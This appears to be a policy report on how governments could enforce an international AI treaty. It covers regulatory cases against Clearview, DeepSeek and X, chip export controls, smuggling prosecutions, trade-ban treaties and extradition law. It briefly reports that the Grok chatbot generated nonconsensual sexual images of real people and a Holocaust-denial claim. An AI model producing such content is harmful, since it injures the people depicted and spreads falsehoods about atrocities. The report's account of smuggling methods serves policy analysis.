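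The judges sent the case back for a decision on whether Clearview had broken the law. On 19 December 2025, before that decision was made, they gave Clearview permission to take the case to the Court of Appeal, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). Three and a half years after the fine, British courts had still not ruled on whether Clearview broke the law. A data regulator can tolerate such a delay, but an AI developer could train several generations of models in that time.

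### DeepSeek in Italy

Italy moved much faster against DeepSeek, the Chinese developer of R1. On 28 January 2025 its data-protection authority, the Garante, asked the two companies behind the chatbot what personal data they collected and where they stored it. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. Two days later the Garante ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data immediately and opened an investigation. The app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores.

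The Garante needed no help from China for this. But its order applied to DeepSeek's service, and the model was already available elsewhere. DeepSeek had published R1's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, on 20 January under a licence that lets anyone copy and use them. Microsoft started offering R1 on its own cloud service the day before the order. Anyone in Italy with suitable hardware could also download R1 and run it without sending any data to DeepSeek.

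The order could still protect Italians' personal data, which was its purpose. To stop people using the model itself, a government would have to pursue every company that hosted it and everyone who kept a copy. It could deal with the large cloud companies, but not with all the private copies. Regulators therefore have the most influence over an open model before its release, and hardly any if the developer has no business in their territory by then.

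DeepSeek later became more cooperative. In June 2025 Italy's competition authority opened a separate case, arguing that the chatbot did not warn users clearly enough that it could produce false information. The authority closed the case in January 2026 after DeepSeek made binding commitments to improve the warnings. DeepSeek had earlier said that European law did not apply to it. It presumably negotiated this time because it wanted to keep its Italian users and clearer warnings were a small concession. This is weak evidence of how it would respond to an order to stop training.

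### X and Grok in France

X has an office in Paris and a larger presence in France than Clearview had in Europe. The cybercrime unit of the Paris prosecutor's office began investigating X in January 2025 over suspected manipulation of its algorithms and fraudulent extraction of data. In November 2025, the unit added suspected complicity in distributing child abuse images and suspected denial of crimes against humanity, according to Emirates 24|7's *Why French prosecutors are investigating Elon Musk's X*. Prosecutors said that X had replaced an established child-protection tool with its own system, and that X's reports to the American centre for missing children then fell by 81.4 percent between June and October.

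Much of the case is about Grok, the chatbot that Musk's company xAI built and offers through X. Grok generated sexual images of real people without their consent. It also generated a claim in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz were for disinfection, and later retracted it.

French police searched X's Paris office on 3 February 2026, with officers from Europol, the EU's police agency, present. Associated Press' *Paris prosecutors raid X offices as part of investigation* (2026) reports that prosecutors also summoned Musk, and that Britain's data regulator had opened its own investigations of X and xAI. Prosecutors wanted to question Musk and X's former chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, as the managers responsible at the time, but neither came to the voluntary interviews set for 20 April.

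Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 18 April that the US Justice Department had refused in a letter to help the French, and had accused them of using criminal law to regulate speech contrary to the American constitution. According to *French prosecutors summon Elon Musk* (Petrequin, 2026), the letter also accused France of interfering with an American business. Paris prosecutors responded that they had no knowledge of any such letter (CP24, *Paris prosecutors reject accusation in rift with Musk over X probe*, 2026). A refusal would keep French prosecutors from getting evidence held in the United States, but it could not stop the search in Paris or the rest of the investigation in France.

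On 7 May the prosecutor handed the case to investigating judges, who have stronger powers. According to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026), the prosecutor asked them to place Musk, Yaccarino and three companies, including xAI, under formal investigation. If the suspects ignored a summons, the judges could issue a warrant with the same legal effect as placing them under formal investigation. In late August Johanna Brousse, the head of the cybercrime unit, was still calling for Musk to be placed under formal investigation, in a book previewed in Noude's *Elon Musk* (2026).

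France has carried out a search and has an active criminal case, but there has been no trial and no testimony from Musk. Its influence on Grok is hard to separate from that of other governments. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked the chatbot in January 2026. That month, X stopped Grok from editing photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing, and blocked some other image requests only in countries where such images were illegal. The threat of losing users probably led X to change Grok sooner than the criminal law did.

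### Making managers personally liable

When a company has no assets to seize, authorities can pursue the people who run it. In October 2025 the campaign group noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview AI and its managers. The GDPR lets member states add criminal penalties for some violations, and Austria did so in section 63 of its Data Protection Act. CADE's *Noyb files criminal complaint against Clearview AI over mass facial-recognition data scraping* notes that the managers could face prison if the case proceeds. The complaint is only a request, and Austrian prosecutors decide whether to bring charges.

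Aleid Wolfsen, chairman of the Dutch regulator, had similarly said it would investigate whether it could fine Clearview's managers personally. According to PPC Land's *Criminal charges filed against Clearview AI after regulatory fines fail*, directors are liable if they know about the violations, have the authority to stop them, and consciously let them continue. This would also be a good test for an AI treaty, because it would apply to an executive who ordered a prohibited run after a warning but not to a junior engineer who had no power to cancel it.

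Personal liability has little effect on managers until they travel. Noyb's complaint makes this point about Clearview's executives, who would be most exposed if they came to Europe. When Pavel Durov, the founder of the messaging service Telegram, flew to Paris in August 2024, French police arrested him at the airport, and judges brought preliminary charges over criminal activity on the platform. Within a month, Telegram announced that it would respond to valid legal requests by giving authorities the phone numbers and internet addresses of users who broke its rules.

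Musk is a harder target than Durov, who is a French citizen. A commentary on Lawfare argues that Musk never really risked the same treatment, because he has American citizenship and the support of the American government. An AI executive whose government saw the company as a national asset would have similar protection. The executive would still have to avoid some countries. That is inconvenient for someone who needs foreign investors and customers, but it hardly matters to the head of a state laboratory.

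### Does a market rule change the model itself?

For an AI treaty, it matters whether a company that obeys one country's rules changes its technology everywhere or only what it does in that country. Schwab and colleagues describe two opposing views. Christoph argues that companies can divide AI compliance by market in a way they could not with data protection. Companies had to rebuild their data systems for the GDPR, so running a weaker version elsewhere made little sense, but an AI company can sell the same model worldwide and give its European customers fuller documents. Iradukunda argues that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models apply to the model itself, so making a separate version for each market would cost too much.

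Each is probably right about a different kind of rule. X's country-by-country blocks show how easily a company can change what a chatbot will produce in one place. A requirement to test a model for dangerous abilities is different, because the test results are useful everywhere. But neither kind of rule prevents training, and a company that objected to the testing could release its model everywhere except the EU.

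### Certifying countries instead of companies

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Trager, Harack and colleagues propose a way for many states to coordinate market pressure. An international organisation would certify countries whose AI regulation and enforcement met a common minimum standard. Participating states would bar imports of products that contained AI from uncertified countries or whose supply chains relied on it. They could also refuse to export AI inputs, such as specialised chips, to those countries.

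Each government would license its own developers and the organisation would check the government's work, so the organisation would not need inspectors in every laboratory. This would expose fewer trade secrets to foreigners. Companies in an uncertified country would also want their government to adopt the rules, because even a careful company would lose its exports if the government did not.

Aviation, one of the models Trager and colleagues use, provides encouraging evidence for this design. The American aviation regulator grades foreign governments on how well they supervise their airlines. It downgraded Mexico in May 2021, which barred Mexican airlines from adding new routes to the United States. Mexico reformed its aviation law and regained the top grade in September 2023. The United States did not have to fine or arrest anyone in Mexico. But Mexico wanted the flights, and the two governments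 largely agreed about what makes an airline safe.

The import ban would be harder to enforce for AI. Customs officers can see which airline a plane belongs to, but they cannot tell by inspecting a medicine or a car part whether an uncertified model was used to design it. States could ask importers for declarations, but checking them would require access to the foreign company's records. A ban on AI services and on products with built-in models would be much easier to enforce, but it would not block many of the economic benefits an uncertified country gained from its AI.

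### Would exclusion stop a project that is not about sales?

Certification works best against a company that needs foreign customers. Frontier models are expensive, and investors who expect worldwide sales may refuse to fund a company that has lost half its market. The threat of exclusion alone could change such a company's plans before it begins a training run. Once the company is excluded, it has less to lose from further violations, so members should increase the pressure in steps.

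But losing one large market does not necessarily hold a developer back. The leading American companies built the strongest models in the world with very little business in China. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT there, and Chinese law requires chatbots to go through a government process before public release. A Chinese developer excluded from the West would still have a very large market at home. A developer in a small country would be hurt much more, unless its government funded it.

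Exclusion would achieve little against a government project that seeks military or strategic advantage, since the government may never intend to sell the model. It might even prefer exclusion to membership, because foreign regulators would not be asking it for documents. Trager and colleagues limit their proposal to civilian AI, so it was not designed for such a project. The government might still give way if sanctions on its other exports hurt enough, but members would then be restricting its general trade to influence its AI policy, which would do more harm to people who have nothing to do with that policy.

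Even a state laboratory with no customers has to get chips and other equipment from abroad, unless its country can make everything it uses. The companies that make this equipment may be in countries that have joined the treaty.

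## How far do controls on chips, trade and money reach?

A treaty member can stop companies on its territory from selling chips to an outsider, just as it can with weapons. Export controls can reach further. The United States and, more recently, China claim authority over some goods that have left their territory, and even some that were never there, and require anyone who handles those goods to obey their rules. This matters most for case 4, in which the engineer works entirely in her own country. No treaty party can arrest her there, but the chips in her data centre have probably passed through several other countries.

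### How a chip made abroad comes under American law

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, controls exports of goods that have both military and civilian uses. Its regulations cover goods in the United States, American-made goods anywhere in the world, and foreign goods in which controlled American parts make up more than a set share of the value, usually 25 percent. The *foreign direct product rule* extends the controls to foreign-made goods with no American parts if they were made using American technology. An early form of the rule dates from 1959, but it became important in 2020, when BIS used it to cut the Chinese company Huawei off from chips made in Taiwan. A version of the rule has covered AI chips since October 2022.

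Suppose a factory in Taiwan makes an AI chip for a European designer, and a reseller in Germany wants to send it to China. The rule applies in four steps:

1. *Is the chip powerful enough?* BIS multiplies the trillions of operations a chip can do each second by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works with. A score of 4,800 brings the chip under the strictest control. An Nvidia H100 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800.
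2. *Did American technology help to make it?* It is enough if one major piece of equipment in the factory is a product of controlled American technology. Every factory that makes such chips has some, because American firms dominate several kinds of chip-making machine.
3. *Where is it going?* The rule applies if the seller knows, or has good reason to know, that the chip is going to a restricted country or to a company with its headquarters in one.
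4. *Does the seller have a licence?* If not, the sale from Germany to China breaks American law, although no American took part and the chip was never in the United States.

BIS widened these controls in November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, or moving them within those countries, now requires a licence, with an exception for American-owned buyers. The rule also restricts chips for data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or parents in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. According to The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), this should hurt Chinese companies that train their models in places such as Malaysia and Thailand. The rule is the closest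 existing law to case 2, where the engineer rents chips in another country, but it depends on where the customer's company is based, not on what she does with the chips.

A foreign reseller who deliberately breaks the rules risks up to twenty years in an American prison and a fine of up to $1 million for each violation. It is also an offence to buy, store, finance or repair a chip knowing that it was exported illegally.

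People who never visit the United States can ignore the prison sentence, but a company may not be able to ignore a denial order, which forbids anyone to supply it with goods covered by the regulations. In April 2018 BIS imposed one on ZTE, a Chinese maker of telephone equipment, for making false statements about an earlier export case. ZTE could no longer get American chips, and within a month it announced that its main operations had stopped. It paid $1 billion and put another $400 million in escrow to get the order lifted. BIS didn't need to arrest anyone in China, but the order worked only because ZTE depended on American parts.

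Other governments have often tolerated this reach without agreeing that it is lawful. In 1982 the United States tried to stop European companies from using American technology to build a Soviet gas pipeline. The European Community replied that goods and technology have no nationality, and a Dutch court ordered an American company's subsidiary to deliver its equipment despite the ban. The United States dropped the measures later that year.

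Consent is a better legal argument, because a buyer who signs an American end-user certificate has promised to follow the rules, though a later owner may not have. A treaty would help because the countries that make and trade chips would all adopt the control as their own law. Taiwan or Germany could then act under its own territorial jurisdiction, without anyone having to argue about a chip's nationality.

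### Lists, sanctions and the dollar

BIS can also restrict goods according to who receives them. Its Entity List names foreign companies, laboratories and people, and suppliers in any country need a licence to send them goods covered by the regulations. BIS usually refuses to grant one. Officials add a name by majority vote, without hearing from the company first, and remove one only by unanimous vote. For some names, including Huawei, the foreign direct product rule also covers many ordinary chips. A listing does not freeze the company's money or forbid anyone to buy from it.

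Treaty members could use such a list quickly against a laboratory outside the coalition, since they would need evidence of a prohibited project but not proof of a crime. The laboratory could respond by ordering through a new company. In September 2025, BIS tried to limit this by extending listings to subsidiaries at least half owned by listed companies. That November, it suspended the change for a year as part of a trade truce with China.

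The US Treasury controls money through sanctions. Primary sanctions freeze a listed person's American assets and forbid Americans to deal with that person. Secondary sanctions target foreigners whose dealings with that person have no American link. Suppose the Treasury lists the engineer's laboratory, and a bank in Turkey keeps paying the laboratory's suppliers in lira. The bank has broken no law that binds it, but the Treasury can forbid American banks to hold accounts for it. Without those accounts, the bank could not easily make dollar payments for any of its customers, so it would probably stop serving the laboratory.

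Secondary sanctions can work on a large scale. In December 2023 the United States threatened to penalise foreign banks that financed Russia's arms industry, and during 2024 many Chinese banks delayed or refused payments from Russia, including some for ordinary goods. Supporters say a country may decide whom its own banks deal with. Critics say the purpose is to make foreigners obey a law that does not apply to them. Both descriptions are accurate, which is partly why governments still argue about whether such sanctions are lawful.

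Paying in dollars can create a link to the United States even when the buyer and seller are both foreign, because banks normally settle dollar payments through accounts there. In 2017 CSE TransTel, a Singapore company working on energy projects in Iran, paid about $12 million to settle a sanctions case with the US Treasury. It had sent more than $11 million to its suppliers from a bank account in Singapore. The Treasury argued that because the payments were in dollars, the company had caused other banks, some of them American, to break US sanctions.

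The same argument would often apply to an AI company that buys servers from abroad, but it would not apply to a state laboratory that pays its staff in local currency and buys domestic chips. The link is also a weak basis for jurisdiction, much like the link created when an email happens to pass through an American server.

### Whom American prosecutors have caught

Recent smuggling cases show that these powers reach people as well as companies. On 1 October 2026, American authorities arrested Greg Lui, owner of the Californian computer company EarthMade. The U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) alleges that Lui used false paperwork and shipments through third countries to send restricted servers to China. Kovar's *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (2026) reports that, according to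 the indictment, the route ran through Malaysia and Singapore, and two Malaysian shipping companies paid EarthMade more than $176 million in ten months.

Other alleged smugglers used similar methods. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) describes Janford Realtor, a Florida company that, despite its name, never took part in a property deal and allegedly bought Nvidia chips for China. The department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, on Operation Gatekeeper, alleges that workers in American warehouses replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, SANDKYAN. According to the department's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint* (2025), ALX Solutions shipped to freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia but received payments from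 Hong Kong and China.

Suppliers sometimes stopped chip sales before any official did. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* concerns three men who allegedly ordered $170 million of servers in the name of a Thai company. The seller noticed that nobody from that company was copied on the emails, the chip maker could not verify the buyer, and the order fell through.

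The largest case involves servers made by Super Micro, an American company that prosecutors have not charged. In March 2026 the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleged that a firm in Southeast Asia had bought about $2.5 billion of servers and sent large numbers of them to China in unmarked boxes, while thousands of non-working copies stood in a warehouse for inspectors to count. The department's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) records that prosecutors added a Chinese executive, Shuwei Shao, to the case on 8 December. Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026) reports that Shao allegedly hid orders for Megaspeed, a Singapore company that describes its business as lawful.

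These six cases have seventeen defendants. The table is based on the department's announcements. Later outcomes come from Inquisitr, EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) and *Man pleads guilty in $4 million Tampa scheme to smuggle Nvidia chips* (Axelbank, 2026).

| Case | Accused | Place of arrest | Outcome by 8 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALX Solutions (August 2025) | Two Chinese nationals living in California | United States; one surrendered | Charged |
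| Janford Realtor (November 2025) | Two Americans and two Chinese nationals, all living in the United States | Florida, Alabama and California | A Tampa man has pleaded guilty; others charged |
| Operation Gatekeeper (December 2025) | A businessman from Texas | United States | Pleaded guilty |
| | A Canadian living in Ontario | Virginia | Charged |
| | A Chinese citizen living in New York | New York | Charged |
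| Super Micro servers (March and December 2026) | An American co-founder of the company | United States | Pleaded not guilty; awaiting trial |
| | A Taiwanese broker | United States | Pleaded guilty |
| | A Taiwanese manager | None | At large, living in Taiwan |
| | A Chinese executive | None | At large, believed to be in China |
| Thai orders (March 2026) | Two Americans | Surrendered in the United States | Charged |
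| | A Chinese national living in Hong Kong | In a Californian court the day after his arrest | Charged |
| EarthMade (October 2026) | A businessman from California | United States | Charged |

At least ten of the seventeen are foreign nationals, so being foreign gives little protection, but staying outside the United States gives a great deal. Three of the people in custody or before the courts lived in Canada, Taiwan and Hong Kong, and US authorities seem to have arrested all three while they were visiting the United States. The two who stayed away are still free, and none of the announcements reports an arrest in another country. Prosecutors often keep charges secret until a suspect travels, so other people abroad may also have been charged.

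The cases are also a limited test of the law, because most involve chips or servers that left the United States, which gives American prosecutors an ordinary territorial claim. None clearly depends on a sale between foreigners of a chip that was never in the United States, as a case against the German reseller would.

### Enforcement in the countries along the route

Local police can arrest people whom American authorities cannot. EconoTimes reports that prosecutors in the Taiwanese port of Keelung indicted nine people in August 2026 and alleged that 74 of 130 advanced servers had entered China. In February 2025 Singapore charged two Singaporeans and a Chinese national with fraud for allegedly lying to suppliers about where servers were going. The servers had been sent on to Malaysia. Singapore used its fraud law because it does not consider itself bound to enforce export controls that another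 country adopts alone.

Malaysia has a more direct rule. Since July 2025, anyone exporting American AI chips from the country, or moving them through it, has had to get a permit and notify the government thirty days ahead. The new American licensing rule now covers both Malaysia and Singapore, and Singapore was reviewing it in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers*. Under a treaty, the two countries could make the same conduct a crime in their own law, and their courts would then not need to treat a breach of the chip controls as a lie to a supplier.

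### How many chips still get through

Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because smugglers leave few records.

Prosecutors in the Super Micro case allege that at least $510 million of servers went to China in about three weeks in the spring of 2025. That would buy roughly 16,000 H100s at the price Scher and colleagues give. By the same source's figures, that many H100s working together could complete a run of 10²⁴ operations, the limit in the MIRI draft treaty, in less than a day. The true number of chips may be lower because servers contain other expensive parts, but any newer chips among them would be faster.

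Some chips reach restricted users through purchases that look legal. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) summarises a CBS News investigation that found Chinese-owned companies in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to firms in Southeast Asia. A control based on the buyer's location misses such companies unless officials also check who owns them.

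Whether the controls have failed depends on their aim. They have made chips scarcer and more expensive in China, which helps if the aim is to stay ahead. A treaty meant to prevent every prohibited run would need to stop nearly all large shipments, and there is no evidence in this record that export controls alone can do that.

### China's controls

China has copied the American method to control materials whose supply it dominates. It refines about 90 percent of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, electric motors and chip-making machines. On 9 October 2025 its commerce ministry announced that foreign companies would need a Chinese licence to trade some foreign-made goods between other countries. The rule applied if controlled Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of the goods' value, or if Chinese rare-earth technology had helped to produce them. The ministry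 would review licence applications case by case if the goods were for making advanced chips or for AI research with potential military uses.

The clauses on foreign-made goods were due to start on 1 December 2025, but never did. After a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi, China suspended the October rules until 10 November 2026. It could let them take effect by not renewing the suspension. It also kept its April 2025 rule requiring licences to export seven rare earths.

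In October 2026 the ministry proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not using them through a website or app. A Chinese company would therefore need a licence to install such a model in a Malaysian data centre, but could serve Malaysian customers from China without one. Technology that is already public is exempt. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

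If China joined an AI treaty, it could use these powers to stop its own companies from taking models and expertise to countries outside the treaty. If it stayed out, it could use the rare-earth rules against the coalition's chip factories, and the coalition would have to weigh that risk before cutting off China's supply of chips.

### Treaties that shut non-members out of trade

Some older treaties required members to restrict trade with non-members. The 1987 Montreal Protocol on gases that damage the ozone layer did this most successfully. Its Article 4 required members to stop importing the gases from non-members, later to stop exporting the gases to them, and then to stop importing products from them that contained the gases, such as refrigerators. South Korea, which had planned to expand production, joined in 1992 partly because it feared the restrictions would hurt its exports. Every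 UN member state has now joined.

The trade bans were one reason among several. Developing countries had ten extra years to comply and a fund that paid their costs, and chemical companies had found substitutes that they were happy to sell. China and India joined only after the other parties had agreed to create the fund. In *Environment and Statecraft*, Barrett (2003) still considers the trade restrictions essential, because they removed the advantage of staying out while others complied. That is plausible, but the effects of the bans and the money are hard to separate when countries faced both at once.

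Article 4 of the protocol let parties trade normally with a non-party that could show it met the treaty's limits. A similar clause in an AI treaty would suit Taiwan, and it would be fairer to any government that accepted the limits but disliked the institution. The parties also considered banning products made with the gases but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with them, and decided in 1993 that this was not feasible. A ban on goods designed with prohibited AI would face the same difficulty.

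The Chemical Weapons Convention uses narrower trade restrictions. Since 2000 it has barred its parties from trading a middle category of dangerous chemicals with non-parties, and parties require end-use certificates before exporting more common ones to them. Before the US Senate voted on the convention in 1997, American chemical companies lobbied for it, warning that they could lose hundreds of millions of dollars a year in exports if the United States stayed out. The convention has 193 parties, but Egypt, Israel and North Korea remain outside for reasons that have little to do with trade. Membership does not guarantee compliance either, since Syria used chemical weapons again after joining in 2013.

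The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering, works without a treaty. Its members are a few dozen governments, but it judges nearly every country and publishes lists of those with weak controls. In 2000 and 2001 it named 23 countries and territories as uncooperative, and by October 2006 it had removed them all, mostly after they changed their laws. Today countries on its "grey list" face closer monitoring, and those on a much shorter blacklist can face financial restrictions. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021) found that grey-listing reduced the money flowing into a country by an average of 7.6 percent of its GDP.

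Much of that pressure comes from banks, which avoid listed countries because checking customers there is expensive. An AI list could work similarly if cloud companies, insurers and investors treated a listed country as a risk. But FATF has been far more effective against small financial centres than against powerful states. It suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but has not blacklisted it, despite repeated requests from Ukraine. A government can also pass the laws FATF wants and then hardly enforce them, which would be a serious problem if someone were hiding a training run.

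### Would trade bans work for AI?

World trade law would probably allow carefully designed restrictions. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) normally have to treat one another's goods equally and avoid import and export bans, but they can make exceptions to protect human life or essential security interests. In one dispute, the WTO's judges eventually accepted an American ban on shrimp from countries that did not protect sea turtles, after the United States had seriously tried to negotiate and had let those countries use other methods that worked as well. An AI coalition would have a stronger case if it did the same and, like the Montreal Protocol, exempted non-parties that comply with its rules.

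The security exception is less certain. A WTO panel ruled in 2019 that judges may check whether a real emergency in international relations exists, and governments disagree about whether AI development amounts to one. A ban on selling AI chips would be easier to defend than the MIRI draft's controls on ordinary processors. A state that lost such a case could appeal to a body that has had no judges since 2020, which would leave the ruling unresolved. Trade law is therefore unlikely to stop a determined coalition, but an outsider could cite it to justify its own restrictions.

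Supply is the larger problem. The Montreal Protocol's founders made most of the world's ozone-damaging gases. A coalition of the United States, China and their close allies would similarly dominate AI chip production, and MIRI thinks no outside country could then produce state-of-the-art hardware. If China stayed out, it could supply other outsiders, though its capacity to do so would be limited. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) estimates that one of China's largest AI data centres, which uses Huawei chips, has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest. But Huawei's chips already handle substantial live traffic for a DeepSeek model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). A long embargo would give China more reason to improve its chips and, eventually, to sell them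 abroad.

Better algorithms also weaken chip controls over time, perhaps faster than Scher and colleagues assumed. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the computation needed for a given ability falls about sixfold each year, not threefold. At that rate, in about two and a half years instead of four, sixteen H100s would be enough for what now needs a prohibited run. No customs service could reliably find so few chips. The coalition could lower its limits, but it would then have to license a great deal of harmless work, and an embargo could no longer target dangerous laboratories without also affecting university departments. By that stage, members would depend much more on finding the people who knew how to do the work, some of whom would be in countries unwilling to hand them over.

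## Can a suspect be arrested abroad and extradited?

A government can't protect the engineer as easily when she travels as when she is at home. In case 3, she goes abroad after doing the prohibited work at home. If she flies to the country that has charged her, police there can arrest her at the airport. If she goes anywhere else, the country that charged her has to request extradition, in which one state formally hands a suspect to another for trial. Suppose Country A, a party to the treaty, has charged her, and she is changing planes in Country C.

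### From the charge to the handover

| Step | What happens | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Charge | A court in Country A issues a warrant, often in secret | Country A may have no valid jurisdiction over work she did at home |
| Notice | Country A alerts foreign police, directly or through Interpol | Interpol rejects political cases, and a public notice warns her not to travel |
| Provisional arrest | Police in Country C hold her while Country A prepares its full request | The two countries may have no extradition treaty, or Country A may miss the deadline |
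| Hearing | A judge in Country C decides whether the law allows extradition | Double criminality, the political-offence exception, human rights or immunity |
| Final decision | A minister in Country C decides whether to hand her over | The minister may think extradition unjust, or want to avoid a diplomatic crisis |
| Trial | Country A tries her | It may try her only for the offences that Country C approved |

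Interpol, the international police organisation, circulates "red notices", which ask police in its 196 member countries to find people and hold them for extradition. Each country decides what legal force to give a red notice, and American police cannot arrest someone on one alone. Interpol's constitution also forbids it to act in political or military matters, and the engineer's government would certainly invoke that rule if she worked on a state project. For an important suspect, prosecutors may do better to keep the charge secret and ask one country to arrest her once they know her travel route.

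Without an extradition treaty, the case may go no further. The United States generally surrenders people only under a treaty, while some other countries will also do so without one if they expect the same in return. An AI treaty could let parties that have no extradition treaty with each other use it as one, as the 1970 hijacking convention does. The United States and China, which MIRI wants as founders, would need this because they have no extradition treaty with each other. They do sometimes cooperate without one. In July 2026, at the request of the US authorities, police at a Shanghai airport handed over an American suspected of serious violent crimes, according to CRI's *Cina* (2026), a Chinese state-media report. But China was sending a foreigner back to his own country, and had little reason to protect him.

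Many countries refuse to extradite their own citizens. Russia's constitution and China's extradition law forbid it, and Germany allows it only to other EU countries and international courts. Once the engineer is home, she therefore probably can't be extradited. If the AI treaty required parties to prosecute or extradite suspects, a party that refuses to extradite its own citizens would at least have to consider prosecuting them, but a non-party would not.

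Extradition law also makes an exception for political offences, such as treason and sometimes violence in a political struggle. In 1984 an American judge refused on this ground to extradite Joseph Doherty, a member of the Irish Republican Army who had killed a British soldier in Belfast. The American and British governments then agreed on a new treaty that removed the exception for most violent crimes. The engineer's lawyers could argue that she had only gone against another country's technology policy, on her own government's behalf. The drafters of an AI treaty could prevent most of these arguments by forbidding parties to treat the offence as political, as recent terrorism conventions do.

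Courts may also block an extradition because of how the suspect would be treated afterwards. In *Soering v United Kingdom* (1989), the European Court of Human Rights held that Britain could not send a murder suspect to Virginia, where he might spend years on death row. Britain extradited him only after the United States ruled out a capital charge. In *Liu v. Poland* (2022), the same court stopped the extradition of a Taiwanese fraud suspect to China because of the risk of ill-treatment in Chinese prisons. If China helped to found the AI coalition, its European partners would probably be unable to send suspects there, even if the AI treaty required it. They would have to try them at home or send them to another member.

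Under the *speciality rule*, Country A may try her only for the offences that Country C approved, unless Country C agrees to more. The Bahamas extradited Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, to the United States in 2022. It had not agreed to a charge over illegal political donations, so prosecutors dropped that charge.

A minister often has the final say on extradition, even after the courts have approved it. British police arrested Augusto Pinochet in London in 1998 on a Spanish warrant, and British courts allowed his extradition for some of the alleged torture. In March 2000, the Home Secretary let him return to Chile because of his poor health.

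### The Meng Wanzhou case

On 22 August 2018, a court in New York issued a warrant for Meng Wanzhou, the chief financial officer of Huawei and the daughter of its founder. Canadian police arrested her on 1 December as she changed planes in Vancouver, according to a timeline by Global News. Silver (2020) points out in *Extraditing the Individual in the Meng Wanzhou Decision* that she was flying from Hong Kong to Mexico and had not planned to stay in Canada.

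The charges against Meng concerned a meeting at a Hong Kong restaurant in August 2013. Reuters had linked Huawei to Skycom, a company that had offered to sell American computer equipment in Iran despite US sanctions. Meng assured an executive of HSBC, an international bank, that Skycom was only a business partner. Prosecutors alleged that Huawei controlled Skycom and that her false assurances exposed HSBC to American penalties. The meeting was between a Chinese citizen and an executive of a foreign bank. The main American link was that HSBC's US subsidiary handled Huawei's dollar payments.

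Nine days after Meng's arrest, China detained two Canadians, the former diplomat Michael Kovrig and the businessman Michael Spavor, and later charged them with spying. Canada considered the detentions arbitrary and a response to the arrest.

Meng's lawyers argued that the case failed the double criminality test. Canada had repealed most of its sanctions against Iran. The lawyers said a bank in Canada would therefore have risked no penalty by doing the same business, so the same lie told there would not have been fraud.

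Associate Chief Justice Heather Holmes of the Supreme Court of British Columbia rejected this argument on 27 May 2020. In her ruling, *United States v. Meng*, she distinguished two ways of applying the test. One is to compare the legal elements of the two countries' offences. The other, used by Canada and most other countries, is to ask whether the suspect's *conduct* would have been a crime if it had happened on their own territory.

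Holmes agreed with Meng that the evidence showed no real risk to HSBC apart from the American sanctions. But she held that a judge could consider those sanctions as part of the circumstances, as long as Canadian law defined the crime. She relied on a 1905 perjury case, in which a Canadian judge imagined the suspect moving to Canada along with the foreign institutions and laws around him, "excepting, of course, the law supplying the definition of the crime". Meng had allegedly lied to a bank in a way that put it at risk of loss, which Canada punishes as fraud.

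Her lawyers also warned that this approach could lead Canada to help enforce foreign laws it found repugnant. In 1860, a Canadian court relied partly on American slavery laws in an extradition case about an alleged murder in Missouri. Holmes replied that sanctions do not conflict with Canadian values the way slavery does, and that the justice minister must refuse an extradition that would be unjust or oppressive. Silver considers Holmes's reading of double criminality consistent with earlier law but thinks she should also have weighed Meng's individual rights.

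The ruling only let the case continue. The court still had to consider whether the authorities had abused the process, and the minister would then make the final decision (Lim, 2020, *Canadian Judge Dismisses Meng Wanzhou's Application to End Extradition Hearings*). The case was still continuing in September 2021, when Global Affairs Canada's *Statement on passing of 1,000 days* (2021) condemned the continued detention of the two Canadians. A Chinese court had sentenced Spavor to eleven years in prison the month before.

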